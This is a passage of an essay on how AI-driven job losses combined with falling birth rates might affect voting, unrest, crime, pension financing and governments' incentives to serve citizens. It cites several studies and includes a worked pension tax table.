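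Politicians have said little about how AI affects work. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analyzed 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments since 2023. Even in 2026, fewer than 1% were about AI and work. Of the responses politicians proposed, 55.2% would promote AI, for example through investment, and only 2.3% would compensate workers. Radical-right parties mostly described AI as an opportunity, although they had gained votes from workers exposed to robots. If many people lose their jobs to AI, these parties may change their position, or other parties may take up the issue before they do.

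People might also withdraw from politics. In a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries, those who thought AI would mostly replace workers were less satisfied with democracy than those who thought it would create jobs. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) also reports experiments in Britain and the United States. Participants who read that AI would replace workers trusted democracy less and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI than those who read that it would create jobs. They answered just after reading, so the effect might not last. In a statement from LMU, a university in Munich, Armin Granulo suggests that telling people they can still shape AI's future through democratic choices could help.

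### Regions that young people leave

A town's politics can also change because young people move away. Suppose a town has 1,000 voters, and a nationalist party gets the votes of 35% of the 300 youngest and half of the other 700. The party gets 45.5% of the vote. If half the young voters leave, it gets 47.4%, although nobody has changed their mind. The party gains no votes nationally, but it could win more seats where each district elects its own representative.

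Migration can explain only a little of the effect Frey and colleagues found. In the migration study described earlier, one more robot per 1,000 workers slowed the growth of an area's working-age population by 0.78 percentage points per decade. Even if all the missing residents would have voted Democratic, the Republican share in an evenly divided area would have risen by only about 0.4 points in ten years.

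The people who stay may also change how they vote. In *Emigration and Radical Right Populism*, the political scientist Rafaela Dancygier and colleagues found that radical-right parties gained support in parts of Europe that people were leaving. When a town loses its young families, it may also lose its school and shops, and voters may blame the established parties. Fewer births could eventually have a similar effect in places that nobody leaves, but this is a guess, because the researchers studied emigration.

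### Young populations, old populations and unrest

Countries with a larger share of young adults have more armed conflict. In *A Clash of Generations?* (2006), the political scientist Henrik Urdal measured people aged 15 to 24 as a share of everyone aged 15 and over. The risk of conflict within a country rose by more than 4% for each additional percentage point. One explanation is that when many young people compete for few jobs, rebel groups can recruit them cheaply. But countries with young populations also tend to be poor and badly governed, and researchers can only roughly adjust for these differences.

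Low birth rates should reduce this risk. If everyone lived to 85 and the population stayed the same size, people aged 15 to 24 would make up 14% of those aged 15 and over. If the population had instead been shrinking by 1% a year for a long time, which is roughly what the American fertility rate implies without migration, they would make up 10%. Urdal's estimate implies that this smaller share would lower the risk of conflict by about 14%, but rich countries already have little armed conflict.

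Mark Haas extended the argument to wars between countries in *A Geriatric Peace?* (2007). He expected aging powers to spend so much on pensions and healthcare that they could not afford larger armies. This is at best a tendency, since half of Russia's population was about 40 or older when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Ukraine's population was old too.

### Unmarried men without work

If job losses keep men from marrying, as American factory closures seem to have done, some of those men may turn to crime. Valerie Hudson and Andrea den Boer warned in *Bare Branches* (2004) that China and India, where many more boys than girls were being born, would have millions of unmarried men who could threaten public order. Lena Edlund and colleagues tested part of this claim in *Sex Ratios and Crime* (2013). They found that a 1% rise in the ratio of men to women aged 16 to 25 in Chinese provinces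 was associated with 3.4% more crime, and estimated that the surplus of men accounted for about a seventh of the rise in crime since the mid-1990s.

A study of crime after job losses is more relevant, because AI would not change the ratio of men to women. Diogo Britto, Paolo Pinotti and Breno Sampaio linked employment and court records in Brazil for *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime* (2022). They found that workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs became 23% more likely to commit a crime. The whole increase came from young workers and those who had been in their jobs only briefly. Unemployment benefits prevented the increase entirely, but only while they lasted.

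The Brazilian result suggests that money can prevent much of the harm, at least for a while, but it is less clear whether money would prevent political anger. Jacobs found that most workers would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. He also notes that welfare payments do not seem to have stopped workers hurt by earlier automation from turning to populist parties.

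### A small generation without jobs

If AI displaces young workers in countries where births have already fallen, those countries will have a small generation with poor prospects. Studies of young populations don't cover this case well because they mostly attribute the danger to large numbers of young people. The argument that aging populations are more peaceful doesn't either, because it assumes that their few young people will be needed at work.

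Southern Europe after the 2008 financial crisis is probably the closest example of job losses combined with low birth rates. Spain and Greece had very low birth rates, and more than half of the young people looking for work there in 2013 couldn't find any. Young people held mass protests and helped new parties into parliament, and many left for other countries, but there was no armed conflict. If AI cut jobs in every rich country at once, there would be fewer jobs abroad to leave for, and more frustrated young people might stay and protest.

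A small generation also has fewer votes. In the same simplified population, people aged 18 to 34 would make up 25% of potential voters if the population stayed constant, but 19% if it had long been shrinking by 1% a year. Young people would find it harder to win help through elections, which could make protest more attractive, though there would be fewer of them to protest.

### Who pays for pensions

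Most public pension systems use today's workers' contributions to pay today's retirees. Let *L* be the number of workers, *R* the number of retirees, *w* the average wage and *P* the average pension. If a tax on wages at rate *τ* pays for all pensions, then

*τ* = *PR*/(*wL*)

The bottom of the fraction, *wL*, is total wages. This equals output multiplied by the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, so either a smaller workforce or a lower labor share can raise the tax.

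Suppose a country has 1,000 workers and 400 retirees, and each retiree receives a pension of $24,000 a year. Pensions then cost $9.6 million a year. The table shows the tax rate needed to fund them if the number of workers falls to 800, first with the same output per worker and labor share, then with a lower labor share, and finally with AI raising output per worker enough to keep total output unchanged.

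| Workers | Labor share | Output | Total wages | Tax rate on wages alone | Tax rate on all income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | $100 million | $60 million | 16% | 9.6% |
| 800 | 60% | $80 million | $48 million | 20% | 12% |
| 800 | 50% | $80 million | $40 million | 24% | 12% |
| 800 | 50% | $100 million | $50 million | 19.2% | 9.6% |

If the government taxes only wages, the tax rate rises from 16% to 24% when both the workforce and the labor share fall. A tax on all income, including profits, rents and interest, rises only from 9.6% to 12%, because it doesn't depend on who receives the income. In the last row, AI makes up for all the missing workers, and the tax on all income stays at 9.6%. Each worker also earns $62,500, up from $60,000, even though workers as a group receive a smaller share of income.

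Capital is harder to tax than these figures suggest, because owners can move it abroad or invest less. If they responded to the tax in the third row by moving a tenth of their income where it couldn't be taxed, the rate on the rest would have to be 12.6%, still about half the rate on wages alone. If lower investment also reduced output and wages, the advantage over taxing only wages would be smaller.

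Some governments link pensions to wages instead of fixing them in dollars. If retirees receive 40% of the average wage, the tax rate is 0.4 × *R*/*L*, which is 20% with 800 workers regardless of the labor share. But in the third row the average wage is $50,000, so each pension falls to $20,000. Retirees, who vote, then bear part of the loss.

Wages are already a shrinking share of American income. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times (December 2026), and the full-year figure will probably be below half for the first time since records began in 1929. AI can't have caused most of the decline. Another official measure, which also counts some self-employment income, stayed near 64% for decades after the Second World War but had already fallen by about 6 points when Frey and colleagues wrote in 2018.

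Displacement affects pensions much more through lost wages than through lost births. In the first row of the table, if a tenth of workers lost their jobs to AI and nothing replaced their wages, the tax rate would rise at once from 16% to 17.8%. If those people had 15% fewer children, the workforce a generation later would be 1.5% smaller, and the rate would rise from 16% to about 16.2%. Until then, the government would save money on schools.

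Governments usually have to choose between higher taxes, lower pensions and later retirement. A higher tax rate does not by itself make a country unstable, but all three options are unpopular. When France raised its pension age from 62 to 64 in 2023, more than a million people joined the largest protests. A government that could tax the gains from AI would have an easier choice.

### If governments need fewer workers

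A government that raised most of its money from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' work. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If machines can do all of this, states have less reason to serve those interests. Companies and governments could each replace people because AI is cheaper or better, until citizens had little influence left, even if no AI system seized power.

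Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which compares AI to oil. Rulers who can live on oil revenue have less reason to educate their people or listen to them, and economists call the resulting poor growth and bad government the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect companies to replace junior employees first and then work upward. Hiring of young Americans has fallen in jobs exposed to AI, which is consistent with the first step.

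This argument implies that governments could lose interest in supporting families. Suppose a child's schooling and healthcare cost the state $250,000, and the adult later pays $400,000 more in tax than they receive in public services. The state gains $150,000. If AI halves that $400,000, the state loses $50,000. Many governments that pay people to have children do so partly because they fear a shortage of workers and taxpayers, and AI could remove that reason. If they then cut support for parents while young adults were struggling to find work, births could fall further.

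Any effect on political stability is conjecture, because no country has yet replaced most of its workers. The British Industrial Revolution shows how a government may act when displaced workers have little power. Frey and colleagues describe how earlier rulers had often banned labor-saving machines because they feared unrest. The British government instead protected the machines, which it considered vital to trade. When textile workers known as Luddites smashed them between 1811 and 1813, the government sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's army in 1808. Most of the workers could not vote. A fully automated state would not need people to run its factories or serve in its army, as Britain still did.

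### Elections and oil-rich democracies

Governments already spend heavily on people whose work they don't need. Retired people produce little that a state can tax, yet pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets, mainly because retirees vote and workers expect to retire one day. As long as elections are free, displaced workers could also use their votes to demand support.

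Norway has stayed democratic and kept investing in its people despite its oil wealth, perhaps because its democracy was well established before it found the oil. Researchers also dispute the resource curse itself. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic.

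Kulveit and colleagues could answer that elections protect people only if governments have to respect the results. In the past, a government that ignored the results risked strikes and mutinies. If AI ran the factories and the security forces, neither would be much of a threat. Oil has never replaced soldiers or police officers, so Norway's experience can't settle this point.

Companies could also weaken elections even if everyone respects the results. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and given technology firms more reason to seek influence over the rules that govern them. Experiments by Granulo and colleagues suggest that people who expect AI to take their jobs might withdraw from politics, which would leave these firms with less opposition.

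Children can't vote, and if fewer adults become parents, fewer voters will have a direct interest in schools or childcare. An aging democracy could therefore use taxes on AI to keep paying generous pensions while spending less on young adults displaced by AI and on their children.
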